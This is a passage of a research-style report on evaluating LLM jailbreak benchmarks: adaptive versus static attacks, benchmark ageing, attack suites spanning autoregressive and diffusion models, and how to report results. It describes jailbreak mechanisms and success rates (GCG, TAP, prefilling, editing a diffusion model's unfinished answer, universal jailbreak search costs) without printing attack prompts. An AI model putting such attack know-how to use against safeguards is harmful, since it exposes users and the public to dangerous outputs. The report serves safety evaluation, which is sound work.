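Adapted attacks make it harder to compare models. If each model faces a different attack, a lower score may reflect a less skilled tester. Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures are not necessarily comparable across defences. In their contest, 9.3 percent of participants' submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without a defence, and 23.8 percent succeeded with the PromptGuard filter. The filter is unlikely to have made the model that much easier to attack. Participants differed in skill and effort, and some kept submitting after they had found something that worked.

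It helps to keep the effort the same across models, rather than the attack. The same team can spend the same number of hours and queries on each model, and confirm that its methods work by testing them on a weakened copy of each. The old static attacks are still worth running too, because everyone can repeat them exactly.

The number of queries needed depends on the attack method. In its standard form, GCG takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries per request and 25.6 million for a benchmark of 100 requests. An evolutionary search capped at 800 queries per request needs at most 80,000 for the same benchmark. Testers with limited resources can start with a random sample of requests. If an attack breaks 15 out of 20, that is enough to show that the old low score can't be trusted. A sample that small is of little use for confirming that a model is safe.

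### Does every system fall in the end?

Adaptive tests can help people choose between models even if enough effort breaks any system, because some defenses have partly withstood them. Models with adversarial training kept nearly half of their accuracy under Athalye and colleagues' attacks. GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting resisted the evolutionary search in more than half of the cases, although Nasr and colleagues expect that more parallel runs would break it too.

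Some protections also work by design. If an agent plans its actions before reading any untrusted material, instructions hidden in that material can't change the plan. Nasr and colleagues left out such agents because the attack was certain to fail against them in most of the scenarios. However, this design limits the kinds of task an agent can handle.

The harder disagreement is about whether to count the computing power and queries an attack needs. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power, and argue that a defence does not offer real security if a day of computing on a cluster of graphics processors can break it. That standard is right for the most dangerous requests, where a single success could do great harm. It seems too strict for a phishing page, because a criminal who needs hundreds of attempts will probably use another tool. A curve of success rate against number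 of queries lets readers apply either standard. With Spotlighting in place, in the cases where the search succeeded, it needed a median of 14 queries for its first success on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 73.5 on GPT-5 Mini. A provider that suspends accounts after 20 suspicious requests would stop many of the attacks on GPT-5 Mini and far fewer of those on Gemini.

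## Checking whether a benchmark is out of date

A thorough adaptive test takes time and skilled people, so many buyers will have only a model's score on a published benchmark. That score may be low because the benchmark is old, regardless of the model's design.

Ageing develops after a benchmark is published, whereas source-model dependence exists from the day of publication and distorts comparisons between relatives of the source models and other models. Ageing can make a benchmark understate the vulnerability of any newer model, including descendants of the source models. For example, Zou and colleagues developed GCG's transferable suffixes on relatives of Llama 2, but Souly and colleagues found that GCG suffixes failed on Llama 3.1 70B, a later model from the same line.

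### Why old benchmarks give low scores

Developers can read public benchmarks and may train a model to refuse the stored prompts or block them with a filter. The prompts then stop working even if the underlying weakness remains. Safety teams have good reason to defend against attacks that people already use, so this isn't necessarily cheating. Maple and colleagues kept their attacks private partly to prevent developers from tuning models to them. They also failed to reproduce some published success rates, and suggest that newer models may be less susceptible to attacks several years old.

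Scores can also fall close to zero. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, removed the near-duplicates from AdvBench and sent the remaining 207 requests to ten models without an attack. Seven of the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 3 percent of the requests. The best and worst of those seven were only five requests apart, so the test could hardly rank them.

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, treat this as a measurement problem and use the Rasch model from educational testing. The Rasch model gives each language model an ability θ and each test item a difficulty β. The probability of passing an item, which here means answering safely, is

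P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

The information one answer gives about θ is P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when the model passes half the time and about 0.01 when it passes 99 percent of the time. A tester using items that easy needs about 25 times as many to measure θ as precisely as with items the model passes half the time.

A suite frozen in 2024 also contains none of the attacks that researchers have invented since. And if its judge is public, developers can optimise against the judge as well as the prompts. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which a developer runs the benchmark's judge inside the product and withholds every answer the judge flags. The product then gets a perfect score, although users still see any harmful answers that the judge misses.

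### Fixed templates against recent models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) shows how little fixed prompts can reveal about a recent model. The study, from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories to attack Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. A later revision added Fable 5.1.

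The fixed attacks came from H4RM3L, a collection of ready-made ways to disguise a request, such as encodings and role-play templates. Franco applied six of them to every request, for 46,956 attempts per model. Franco also ran PAP, which rewrites a request once to make it persuasive, and two adaptive attacks, PAIR and TAP. TAP explores several lines of attack at once.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
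|---|---|---|---|
| H4RM3L (fixed templates) | 80 of 46,956 (0.17%) | 17 of 46,956 (0.04%) | not run |
| PAP (one persuasive rewrite) | 235 of 7,826 (3.00%) | 33 of 7,826 (0.42%) | 597 of 7,826 (7.63%) |
| PAIR (adaptive, part of the requests) | 333 of 4,346 (7.66%) | 177 of 3,766 (4.70%) | not run |
| TAP (adaptive tree search) | 667 of 7,826 (8.52%) | 393 of 7,826 (5.02%) | 685 of 7,826 (8.75%) |

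The rows aren't directly comparable, because each template counts as a separate attempt, while TAP gets several prompts per request. But the gap remains when both are counted per request. Even if every successful template attempt had been on a different request, the templates would have succeeded on only 1.0 percent of the requests to Opus 4.8 and 0.2 percent of those to Fable 5.

Five judge models, one each from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek, voted on the answers that a scoring model had flagged during the attacks. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four judges classified the answer as harmful. The judges differed widely in strictness. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 20.0 percent of the flagged answers, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5 percent. The judges were not given the unflagged answers, so the success rates are lower bounds.

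TAP, from December 2023, did far better than H4RM3L, from August 2024, despite being older. TAP writes new prompts for each target, while H4RM3L's templates stay the same. This suggests that stored prompts go out of date faster than methods for writing them. It isn't proof, because Franco didn't run the templates on an older model to see how well they once worked.

Fable 5 also returned an empty reply to 43.9 percent of the PAP and TAP attempts, compared with 9.0 percent for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got an answer, TAP succeeded about equally often on the two models (9.74 and 10.13 percent). These similar rates don't mean the models are equally safe, because an empty reply gives an attacker nothing and Fable 5 may have left the riskiest prompts unanswered. But a filter that recognises known prompts could produce the same pattern, so testers should count empty replies separately from written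 refusals.

Results also go out of date when the model changes. The combined success rate of PAP and TAP was 5.76 percent for Opus 4.8, 2.72 percent for Fable 5 and 8.19 percent for Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. Franco used a newer attacking model on Fable 5.1, which may explain some of the rise, but a buyer still shouldn't assume that Fable 5's score applies to its successor.

### Thirty attacks rebuilt from papers

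Before a benchmark can include a new attack, someone has to turn the published description into a working program, which can take weeks or months. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) automates this with three AI agents that plan the program, write it and check it against the plan. The agents rebuilt 30 attacks, taking 28 minutes each on average. Eight of the attacks had no usable code available, so the agents worked only from the papers describing them.

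They first ran each attack under conditions as close as possible to those in its paper. The rebuilt attacks' success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones, but individual errors ranged from 16 points too low to 20 too high, with a typical size of 5.7 points. The average also makes the rebuilds look slightly more accurate than they were, because they gave an extra round of repairs to attacks that fell more than 10 points short but not to attacks that overshot. The repairs cut the mean shortfall of the six attacks concerned from 16.2 to 7.6 points, so without the repairs the overall average would have been a point or two below the published rates. Ageing is therefore only one possible reason for a rebuilt attack to score 5 points lower than its paper reported.

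Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on ten models, using AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as judge. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b looked very safe by its mean success rate of 9.13 percent, and half of the attacks never succeeded. But the Mousetrap attack succeeded 82 percent of the time, and the RTS attack 51.1 percent. Without those two, the average would have been about 5 percent, and the suite would have missed the model's worst weaknesses.

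GPT-5.1, from the same company, had different weak points. The JailCon-CIT attack succeeded on 94 percent of requests to GPT-5.1 and on none to gpt-oss-120b. All ten models are autoregressive, so a gap that large can arise without any difference in architecture.

### Old requests in new words

Like the attacks, the plain harmful requests may be out of date. If models have only learned to refuse the exact sentences in AdvBench and HarmBench, reworded versions of the same requests should succeed more often than the originals.

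Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, tested 370 requests from those two benchmarks on five models. They rewrote each request in four ways: as a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. The changes made little difference on average. In 20 comparisons with the original, the rate of harmful answers rose significantly once, for GPT-4o mini in Chinese (from 7.6 to 13.5 percent), and fell significantly five times.

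Responses to individual requests were less stable. Between 5 and 13 percent of requests got a safe answer in the original wording and a harmful one in at least one other version. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14.9 percent of requests succeeded in the original wording and 27.8 percent in at least one of the five versions. Randomness in generation probably doesn't explain this, because repeating the original wording five times on two of the models turned no safe answers into harmful ones. But the models also answered 6 to 18 percent of harmless requests in the original wording and refused them in another version, so the instability is not good evidence that developers trained on the benchmark.

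Golchin and Wetter found a much larger effect. They had GPT-5.1 rewrite each request without words that openly signal bad intent. The mean success rate across ten models rose from 3.86 to 87.54 percent on AdvBench and from 10.55 to 79.10 percent on HarmBench. However, the rewriting also moved many requests into fictional settings, which is itself a familiar jailbreak technique. GPT-5.1 also judged the answers, and it could count an answer as practical even if a user would have to adapt it to the real world. So we can't tell from the study how much of the rise came from removing the telltale words.

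The two studies are compatible because a paraphrase or translation usually keeps words such as "steal", which Golchin and Wetter removed. Models probably react more to obvious signs of bad intent than to the exact sentences in a benchmark. If so, changing a few words in AdvBench won't make it a realistic test.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports large effects from ordinary paraphrases, but it selects the most harmful paraphrase of each request. With 100 answers per wording, Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11 percent of a set of StrongREJECT requests in their original wording and to 61 percent in their most harmful paraphrase. Choosing among several paraphrases gives the attacker extra attempts, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ageing either.

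### Three tests for ageing

To check whether stored attack prompts are out of date, a tester can write new ones that work by the same mechanism and run both sets on the current model with the same harmful requests. The new prompts might be stronger on any model, so the tester should also run both sets on a model that predates the benchmark. Old open models such as Vicuna are still available. If the two sets do equally well on the old model and the new set does much better on the current model, the stored prompts are probably out of date.

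It helps to count both the requests that succeed only with the new prompts and those that succeed only with the old ones. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) warns that ordinary sensitivity to wording can look like the effect of training on test items. If 30 requests succeed only with the new prompts and 5 only with the old ones, that suggests the benchmark is out of date, but if the counts are 20 and 18, the model is just inconsistent.

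Another test compares attacks published before and after the model's training. These are the most extreme results that Fang and colleagues highlight for GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025:

| Attack | Date of paper | Success rate on GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | November 2023 | 0% |
| TAP | December 2023 | 0% |
| AIR | October 2024 | 78% |
| AIM (not the older role-play prompt of that name) | June 2025 | 0% |
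| JailCon-CVT | October 2025 | 90% |
| JailCon-CIT | October 2025 | 94% |

The two oldest attacks failed and the two newest did very well, as expected if attacks weaken with age. But AIR worked a year after publication, and AIM failed after five months. Age alone is a weak guide because newer attacks often work differently from older ones, so the tester should compare old and new attacks of the same kind. For a converted diffusion model such as Dream, the training date of its autoregressive parent also matters.

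The cleanest test compares public and private items. If a benchmark's developers write all the items together, split them at random and publish only one half, a lower success rate on the public half is good evidence that publication affected the score. Private items written later by someone else are less useful because they may differ in topic or difficulty. AILuminate, MLCommons's general safety benchmark, has both a public practice set and a hidden official set. Private items also need to stay private during testing. Maple and colleagues tested only open-weight models, partly because this let them control who kept the prompts.

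### Telling ageing from a poor fit

In this invented example, researchers built a benchmark on model A in 2023. Model B is a 2026 model from the same family, and model C is a 2026 diffusion model. A tester runs three sets of attacks on each model, with 200 requests and the same attempt budget throughout.

| Attacks | A (2023) | B (2026, same family) | C (2026, diffusion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored prompts from 2023 | 60% | 10% | 8% |
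| New prompts, same mechanism | 58% | 40% | 12% |
| Attacks adapted to each model | 65% | 45% | 50% |

B and C look equally safe on the stored prompts, but for different reasons. To estimate the effect of ageing on B, the tester takes the gain from new prompts on B and subtracts the gain on A, which was too old to have learned from the benchmark:

(40 − 10) − (58 − 60) = 32 points.

For C the same calculation gives (12 − 8) − (58 − 60) = 6 points, with a standard error of nearly 6, so it could easily be chance. C's problem is a poor fit between the attacks and the model. The tester can estimate its size from the gain that adaptation brings on C, less the gain it brings on B:

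(50 − 12) − (45 − 40) = 33 points.

New prompts would make the benchmark informative about B, but C would still be at 12 percent, even though it is slightly more vulnerable than B to adapted attacks.

The figure for C could be small even if its developers trained against the old prompts. If the mechanism hardly works on C in any wording, that training has almost nothing to remove. Ageing is hard to detect when the fit is very poor, so the tester should check the fit first.

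The researchers optimised new GCG suffixes on LLaDA-1.5 itself, so old suffixes can't be the reason GCG's success rate was only 16 percent. The requests were public, and safety training may have covered strings like GCG's, but context nesting reached 87 percent on the same requests. A poor fit between GCG and the model is the more likely explanation for the low score.

### Fixed or renewed

Outsiders can repeat a test exactly only if they have its prompts and judge, but publishing these makes the benchmark go out of date sooner. McGregor and colleagues measured this drawback with BenchRisk, which rates how far users can rely on a benchmark. They listed 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users and gave each one a severity. A benchmark earns points for measures that make any of these failures less likely or less serious. For example, unlimited test runs by developers have a severity of 0.8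 and an assumed likelihood of 1, which gives a risk of 0.8. AILuminate restricts such runs, which the raters estimate cuts the likelihood to 0.3 and the risk to 0.24.

BenchRisk's longevity score runs from 0 to 100 and covers the risks that grow with time. Among the 26 benchmarks scored, AILuminate got 75 and ARC-AGI-Private, a reasoning test with hidden questions, got 52. None of the others scored above 28, and 20 of them scored 11 or less. AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench weren't included, but all three publish their requests and would presumably score low too.

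These scores rest on expert judgement, and BenchRisk and AILuminate share at least one author. Little evidence so far shows that the scores predict how long a benchmark lasts. McGregor and colleagues could compare them with how quickly models caught up with human performance on only seven benchmarks. ARC-AGI-Private lasted longest, but the researchers say the sample is far too small to support a conclusion.

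When a benchmark is updated, its new scores may not be comparable with the old ones. In version 0.5 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, attacks raised the rate of unsafe answers by an average of 19.8 percentage points, compared with 7.57 points in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the smaller rise as progress, because the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed. Among the three smaller models in version 1.0, the average rise was still about 21 points.

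Correcting for the judge's errors wouldn't solve this. In the human-labelled sample for version 1.0, the judge flagged 37.9 percent of the harmless answers and missed 16.4 percent of the harmful ones. At those error rates, the expected score would be at least 37.9 percent, but the measured rate under attack was 18.65 percent. The judge must have made errors at a different rate in the full test.

Wang and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps a fixed set of items, whose difficulty they have estimated from the answers of nine reference models. If these items are too easy or too hard for a new model, a search produces others that the model passes about half the time. The reference models then answer the new items, which puts the new items' difficulty on the same scale as that of the old ones.

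That works if items have roughly the same order of difficulty for every model, as the Rasch model assumes, but jailbreaks often don't. In Fang and colleagues' tests, attacks that learn from the target's replies did better than attacks that sample many variants on GPT-4 (71.5 versus 45.0 percent), but worse on GPT-5.1 (26.8 versus 50.9 percent). A scale calibrated only on autoregressive models could be even less accurate for a diffusion model.

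A simpler safeguard is to run both the old and new editions on several models, including some that predate the old edition. If a new model scores 5 percent on the old edition and 30 percent on the new one, while an older model scores about 50 percent on both, the old edition is probably out of date. If both models' scores rise by 25 points, the new edition may just be harder.

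## Designing an attack suite for several architectures

New prompts do little to fix a benchmark whose attacks never suited diffusion models, so a firm that wants to compare LLaDA-1.5 with Llama-3-8B needs a suite whose builders had both kinds of model in mind from the start. Building one takes eight steps:

1. Fix the attacker's goal and access.
2. List each architecture's input surfaces and mark the ones a real user can reach.
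3. Define attacks by mechanism, then implement each mechanism for every architecture.
4. Build the attacks on source models from several families.
5. Keep at least one whole family out of the construction.
6. Give every attack the same attempt budget on every target.
7. Keep some items private.
8. Renew the suite on a schedule.

A builder who starts with existing attacks skips the first two steps, so the meaning of the score depends on the access those attacks happen to need.

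### The attacker's goal and access

The attacker's goal is defined by a list of harmful requests and a rule for counting an answer as harmful. The attacker's access is what they can see and change. A customer typing into a support chat has much less access than a criminal who downloads the weights, so a suite that covers both should report a score for each, because an average would describe neither. The difference is large for Dream, which He and colleagues found far easier to break by editing its unfinished answer than by sending text alone.

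The table lists the main input surfaces of the two architectures.

| Input surface | Autoregressive model | Masked diffusion model | Who can usually reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | Yes | Yes | Anyone |
| System prompt and earlier turns | Yes | Yes | Developers using the API |
| Start of the answer | Yes, by prefilling | Yes | API users, if the provider allows it; anyone with the weights |
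| Text after a gap | Only after training to fill gaps | Yes | API users, if the provider offers it; anyone with the weights |
| Any position in the unfinished answer | No | Yes | Anyone with the weights |
| Decoding settings | Temperature, maximum length | Also the number of steps and the block size | API users, in part; anyone with the weights |

Inception Labs' commercial diffusion models, called Mercury, already let customers supply the text before a gap and, optionally, the text after it. The company's *Create a fill-in-the-middle completion* documents this function, which is meant for completing code in an editor. Its *Create a code edit completion* documents another function, which rewrites a region of code based on the file around it.

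Neither function lets users control the draft freely, and Inception may filter both. But filling one gap resembles the restricted test in which Wen and colleagues allowed only one blank, and DIJA still did much better in that test than plain requests did. A suite that sends Mercury only chat messages would not test these functions.

Inception Labs' *Introducing the Inception API* also describes a setting that displays the diffusion process for an early Mercury model. The setting shows drafts without changing them, so it is not an input surface, but it may help an attacker see which failed attempts came close.

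### Mechanisms instead of prompts

An attack's mechanism, the way it gets past a model's safeguards, can often work on a new architecture in a different form. For example, one mechanism is to make a harmful answer look as if it has already begun. An attacker can do this to an autoregressive model by supplying the first words, and to a masked diffusion model by supplying fragments anywhere in the answer. A suite should treat these as two implementations of one attack.

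In the MLCommons benchmark's taxonomy, Maple and colleagues sort single-turn attacks into four families, eight categories and seventeen mechanisms. They assign each attack to exactly one mechanism, which makes gaps in coverage visible. FAR.AI, a research organisation that ranks the safeguards of leading models, also works from mechanisms. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) usually rewrote published attacks before using them because they expected providers to have blocked the widely circulated versions.

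Some attack mechanisms have no counterpart on another architecture. For instance, an attacker cannot edit the middle of an unfinished answer on an ordinary autoregressive model. The tester should leave that cell of the results blank, since readers would take a zero as evidence of safety. The tester should also try each new attack implementation on a weakened copy of the model.

### Source families and a held-out family

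Models belong to the same family, whatever their architecture, if they share weights or if one learned from the other. By this rule, Dream belongs with Qwen2.5, and DiffusionGemma with Gemma. A suite whose only diffusion sources were Dream and DiffusionGemma would therefore have no diffusion source independent of autoregressive models. At least one source should be a diffusion model trained from scratch, such as LLaDA.

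No member of the held-out family may write, optimise or select attacks, screen requests or serve as judge. Its scores then show how the suite performs on models that had no part in it. To check whether the results depend on architecture, the builders also need two versions of the suite of equal size, one with no diffusion models as sources and one with diffusion sources unrelated to the target. Suppose LLaDA-1.5 scores 15 percent on the first version and 50 percent on the second, while a held-out autoregressive model scores about 55 percent on both. The first version would then have understated LLaDA-1.5's vulnerability by at least 35 points.

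Researchers can easily lose track of which models helped to make the attacks and which are being tested. Maple and colleagues meant to exclude from testing every model that had helped to make the attacks. After running the tests, they discovered that Qwen2.5 7B, one of the eight systems tested, had written prompts for one attack. They kept both the model and the attack, and calculated how much the overlap could matter. If R is the model's rate of unsafe answers over all eleven attacks, dropping one attack lowers R by at most (1 − R)/10, which happens if the dropped attack always succeeded. For R = 30 percent, the maximum drop is 7 percentage points.

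The calculation covers only one attack. Maple and colleagues also used Qwen2.5 7B, along with Gemma 2 9B and DeepSeek-R1, to choose the most effective settings for the attacks in general, which could have raised Qwen's rate on all of them. For the next version, they plan to compare the list of targets with a record of the exact models used in construction. That would catch a repeat of the Qwen problem, but it would miss targets that are only related to those models, such as the two newer Gemma models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the eight systems tested. These relationships did not obviously distort the results this time, since Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both gave fewer unsafe answers when attacked than when not attacked.

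### A crossed table

When attacks from several source families are run on several target families, the results form a table with sources in the rows and targets in the columns. In this invented example, every cell uses the same requests, judge and limit on attempts, and no target is related to the models its attacks came from.

| Attacks built on | Autoregressive targets | Diffusion targets |
|---|---|---|
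| Autoregressive sources | 60% | 15% |
| Diffusion sources | 20% | 65% |
| Average of the two | 40% | 40% |
| Stronger of the two | 60% | 65% |

Attacks developed on autoregressive models make diffusion models look four times as safe. That comparison suits someone worried about copied jailbreaks, because most jailbreaks now in circulation were developed on autoregressive models.

On the averages, the two kinds of model look equally safe. But the average describes an attacker who picks a source family by tossing a coin, and few readers have that attacker in mind. If a share w of attacks comes from autoregressive sources, the expected success rates are

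autoregressive targets: 60w + 20(1 − w)

diffusion targets: 15w + 65(1 − w).

These rates are equal only when w is one half. If nine in ten attacks come from autoregressive sources, the rates are 56 and 20 percent. Anyone who reports an average should therefore explain where the weights came from.

The stronger of the two results is the one to use when attackers will study the model before attacking it. It is also the best guide to whether to release a model for uses where a single successful attack could do serious harm. Here the two architectures are too close to rank, because with 200 requests per cell, the 5-point difference has a standard error of nearly 5 points.

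Such an attacker could also use both sets of attacks. Together, the sets would succeed on 60 to 80 percent of the requests against autoregressive targets and 65 to 80 percent against diffusion targets, depending on how much their successes overlap. The tester can find the exact figures only by recording which requests each set succeeds on.

The table also shows how much attack success depends on the source model. Attacks succeed 62.5 percent of the time on average when source and target have the same architecture and 17.5 percent when they don't, a difference of 45 percentage points. If the difference were close to zero, attacks from one kind of source model would be enough.

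### Strong transfer and unequal budgets

The example assumes low success rates for attacks that cross architectures, but real attacks can do much better. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) describes jailbreak prompts that LLaDA-MoE, a diffusion model without chat training, wrote for six autoregressive models it had no access to. The researchers generated 2,000 prompts for each request in JailbreakBench. At least one of the 2,000 worked for 88 to 100 percent of the requests, depending on the target model. The 88 percent was for a version of Llama 3 8B trained to resist attacks. GCG, optimised directly on that version, succeeded on 1 percent.

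Even if each prompt had only a 0.1 percent chance of success, 2,000 independent prompts would produce at least one success about 86 percent of the time. The 88 percent therefore can't go in a crossed table beside a rate from 20 attempts.

The study's test on ChatGPT-5 is easier to interpret because each method had 100 prompts per request. LLaDA-MoE's prompts succeeded on 53 percent of requests, Best-of-N on 13 percent, and GCG suffixes transferred from a Llama model on 4 percent. Here, prompts from a diffusion model worked far better on an autoregressive target than suffixes from an autoregressive model did.

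The strength of the attacks also depended on which diffusion model produced them. Dream produced weaker attacks than LLaDA, which the researchers attributed to less training data and to Dream's autoregressive origins. Diffusion models with chat training produced poor attacks. A single diffusion model is therefore a weak basis for a whole row of the table.

*DARWIN* (2026) shows a simple way to equalise budgets. It compares seven attacks, each limited to 60 queries to the target, and reports the average number of queries beside each success rate. The researchers also developed their own attack without using the test requests, which came from HarmBench and AdvBench.

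A small firm can afford this kind of table. With two source families, four mechanisms, 100 requests and 20 attempts per request, it needs 16,000 answers from each target.

### Three suites in use

Three recent suites follow some of the eight steps. One of them, JBDistill from *Jailbreak Distillation*, selects attacks that worked on several source models.

| | JBDistill (2025) | MLCommons v1.0 (October 2026) | FAR.AI leaderboard (August 2026) |
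|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 200 | 264 | 360 |
| Attacks | 500 prompts from four methods; a separate multi-turn version | Eleven attacks in the results | 1,500 combinations of 67 building blocks |
| Models tested | 13 held-out models in the widest test | Eight open-weight systems | Seven closed models |
| Main result | 81.8% average success on ten held-out models | Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% | Hundreds of broadly effective jailbreaks on some models, none on others |
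| Diffusion models tested | None | None | None |
| Attacks adapted to each target | No | No | No |

Zhang and colleagues built JBDistill using Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 7B. They then tested its prompts on 13 other models, including larger and newer relatives of those four, unrelated families such as Qwen and Phi, reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, and specialised models for medicine and code. The prompts generalised better than those of most static benchmarks, succeeding more than 60 percent of the time on all 13 models. On ten of them, the success rate was higher than the average for the source models.

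The group of 13 excludes one model from the main experiment, however, a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers. This training method interrupts harmful answers, and only 7.0 percent of the prompts worked on the model. The low rate was poor evidence of safety, because LLaDA-MoE's prompts broke a Llama 3 8B model with circuit breakers on every request, given 2,000 tries, and the adapted attacks of Nasr and colleagues also succeeded every time against this defence. JBDistill generalised across 13 models but still gave a misleading result for a model with an ordinary architecture but unusual training.

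Maple and colleagues started with about 12,000 requests and chose 264, 24 for each of eleven hazards. They sent them all to twelve systems and kept only requests that at least two systems answered unsafely. Among those, they preferred requests that most systems handled safely. As with StrongREJECT's filter, a model unlike those twelve may therefore have a higher baseline rate of unsafe answers to plain requests.

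Attacks that used role-play or ready-made templates produced unsafe answers 35.7 percent of the time, and attacks that asked for a structured format did so 32.8 percent of the time. Rates for encoding tricks, direct attempts to override the rules and small changes to the wording were between 12.0 and 14.9 percent. For violent crimes, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 1.56 percent without an attack to 16.67 percent with one. The size of that rise is uncertain because the 1.56 percent is based on 3 unsafe answers out of 192.

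Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 did better under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest that the systems may have misunderstood the transformed prompts or recognised them as attacks, or that the judge may have misread the answers. The benchmark's results can't distinguish between these explanations, but the control with harmless requests would help.

FAR.AI's leaderboard tests for universal jailbreaks, which Timm and colleagues define as combinations that work on at least 75 percent of the requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500.

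| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

At these rates, finding one universal jailbreak by random search costs about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's combinations were much stronger than the random ones, but they exposed the same weak areas in the same models. Although the expert didn't tune them to any particular model, a tester's sense of what usually works must come from past targets, presumably almost all autoregressive. A list of the models used would not show this kind of dependence on source models.

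### What the three suites leave out

None of the three suites tested a diffusion model. The target with the most unusual design was LFM2, a model in the MLCommons test that combines attention with short convolutions, but it also generates text from left to right.

The suites also confined their attacks almost entirely to the prompt. Maple and colleagues allow the attacker only a single message. Timm and colleagues list the system prompt, earlier turns and tool results as places to attack, but they sent each combination in their tests as one user message, sometimes with scripted follow-ups. JBDistill's multi-turn version went furthest by supplying a conversation history that includes another model's replies. None of the three used prefilling, gap-filling or edits to an unfinished answer.

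All three also left out attacks that search against the target model. Timm and colleagues excluded them because of their cost, but acknowledged that they can work where static attacks stop making progress. If LLaDA-1.5 got a low score on any of these suites, the firm still wouldn't know whether the model was safe or the attacks were unsuited to it.

### Reporting the results

A report on a suite for several architectures should contain:

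- the success rate for each pair of source family and target family, with the numbers of requests and attempts
- the plain-request baseline for each target, on the same budget
- every model used in construction, and what it did
- the rates for transferred and adaptive attacks side by side, with the access each one needs
- the judge's error rates for each target family

The gap between transferred and adaptive attacks needs careful interpretation because it also depends on the source model. In *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates*, the attack RA succeeded on 6.8 to 9.8 percent of HarmBench's requests when sent directly to four diffusion models. Conversion raised its success rate by about 30 points on average with answers from Mistral and 19 with answers from Vicuna. But Vicuna was the stronger source when the researchers converted AutoDAN for MMaDA on JailbreakBench, with a success rate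 of 85 percent compared with 77 percent for Mistral.

The conversion also gave the attacker access to the unfinished answer, so the gap reflects both a better fit and greater control. Testers can separate the two effects by adding an adapted attack that uses only text. If it does about as well as the one that edits the answer, the extra access made little difference.

### What zero successes allow

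A suite sometimes finds nothing at all. If the true success rate is p, the chance of no success in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95 percent confidence, the tester can rule out any rate for which this chance is below 5 percent. The highest rate that remains is

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Zero successes in 1,000 attempts thus give an upper bound of about 0.3 percent, and zero in 100 give about 3 percent.

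The bound applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. For Claude Fable 5, none of the 1,000 random combinations was a universal jailbreak, so probably no more than about 0.3 percent of the combinations that FAR.AI's random procedure produces are universal jailbreaks. But the building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations. If the procedure drew evenly from 100 million, 0.3 percent would be 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The expert's 500 combinations were not a random sample, so finding no universal jailbreaks among them gives no such bound. Neither result applies to an adaptive attack.

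The attempts must also be independent. Suppose the 1,000 attempts are 20 tries on each of 50 requests. If all the tries on a request tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to 50 attempts than to 1,000, and the bound rises to about 6 percent.

Finally, the judge may have missed some successes. If it detects a fraction TPR of harmful answers, the bound becomes roughly 3/(n × TPR). Missed successes can cause a much bigger problem when the measured success rate has to reach a threshold. In a sample labelled by people, FAR.AI's judge missed 23.6 percent of the harmful answers and flagged 2.3 percent of the others. At those error rates, a combination would have to work on about 98 percent of requests to reach a measured rate of 75 percent.

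In biology the judge missed a third of the harmful answers, so even a combination that always worked would score only about 67 percent on average. This may be part of the reason random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models in the table, including the two that failed often in other areas. But the judge can't have missed every universal jailbreak in biology, since the expert's combinations included ten on an earlier model, Grok 4.3.

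### How much to publish

Besides making a suite go out of date sooner, publishing its details can help attackers. The three suites weigh these risks against openness differently.

JBDistill has the most open release. Zhang and colleagues see no significant risk in releasing their code because code for the attacks it uses is already public. Timm and colleagues gave the developers a full report, then published a redacted version. Governments, safety institutes and established researchers can request the full report.

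Maple and colleagues published their taxonomy, scoring rules, judge's error rates and pooled results. They withheld the prompts, the names of the attacks, the code and the models that make up the judge. They weighed each item against the worst harm it could realistically do, because nobody can take back a published result. They also withheld each system's results for individual hazards, because they could not yet give reliable margins of error.

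When builders withhold material, readers have to rely on their honesty. To their credit, the builders reported that Qwen2.5 7B was both a source and a target, which nobody outside the project could have discovered. The builders include a researcher at Google DeepMind, and two of the eight systems are Google's, so readers also need to know who may see the private items.

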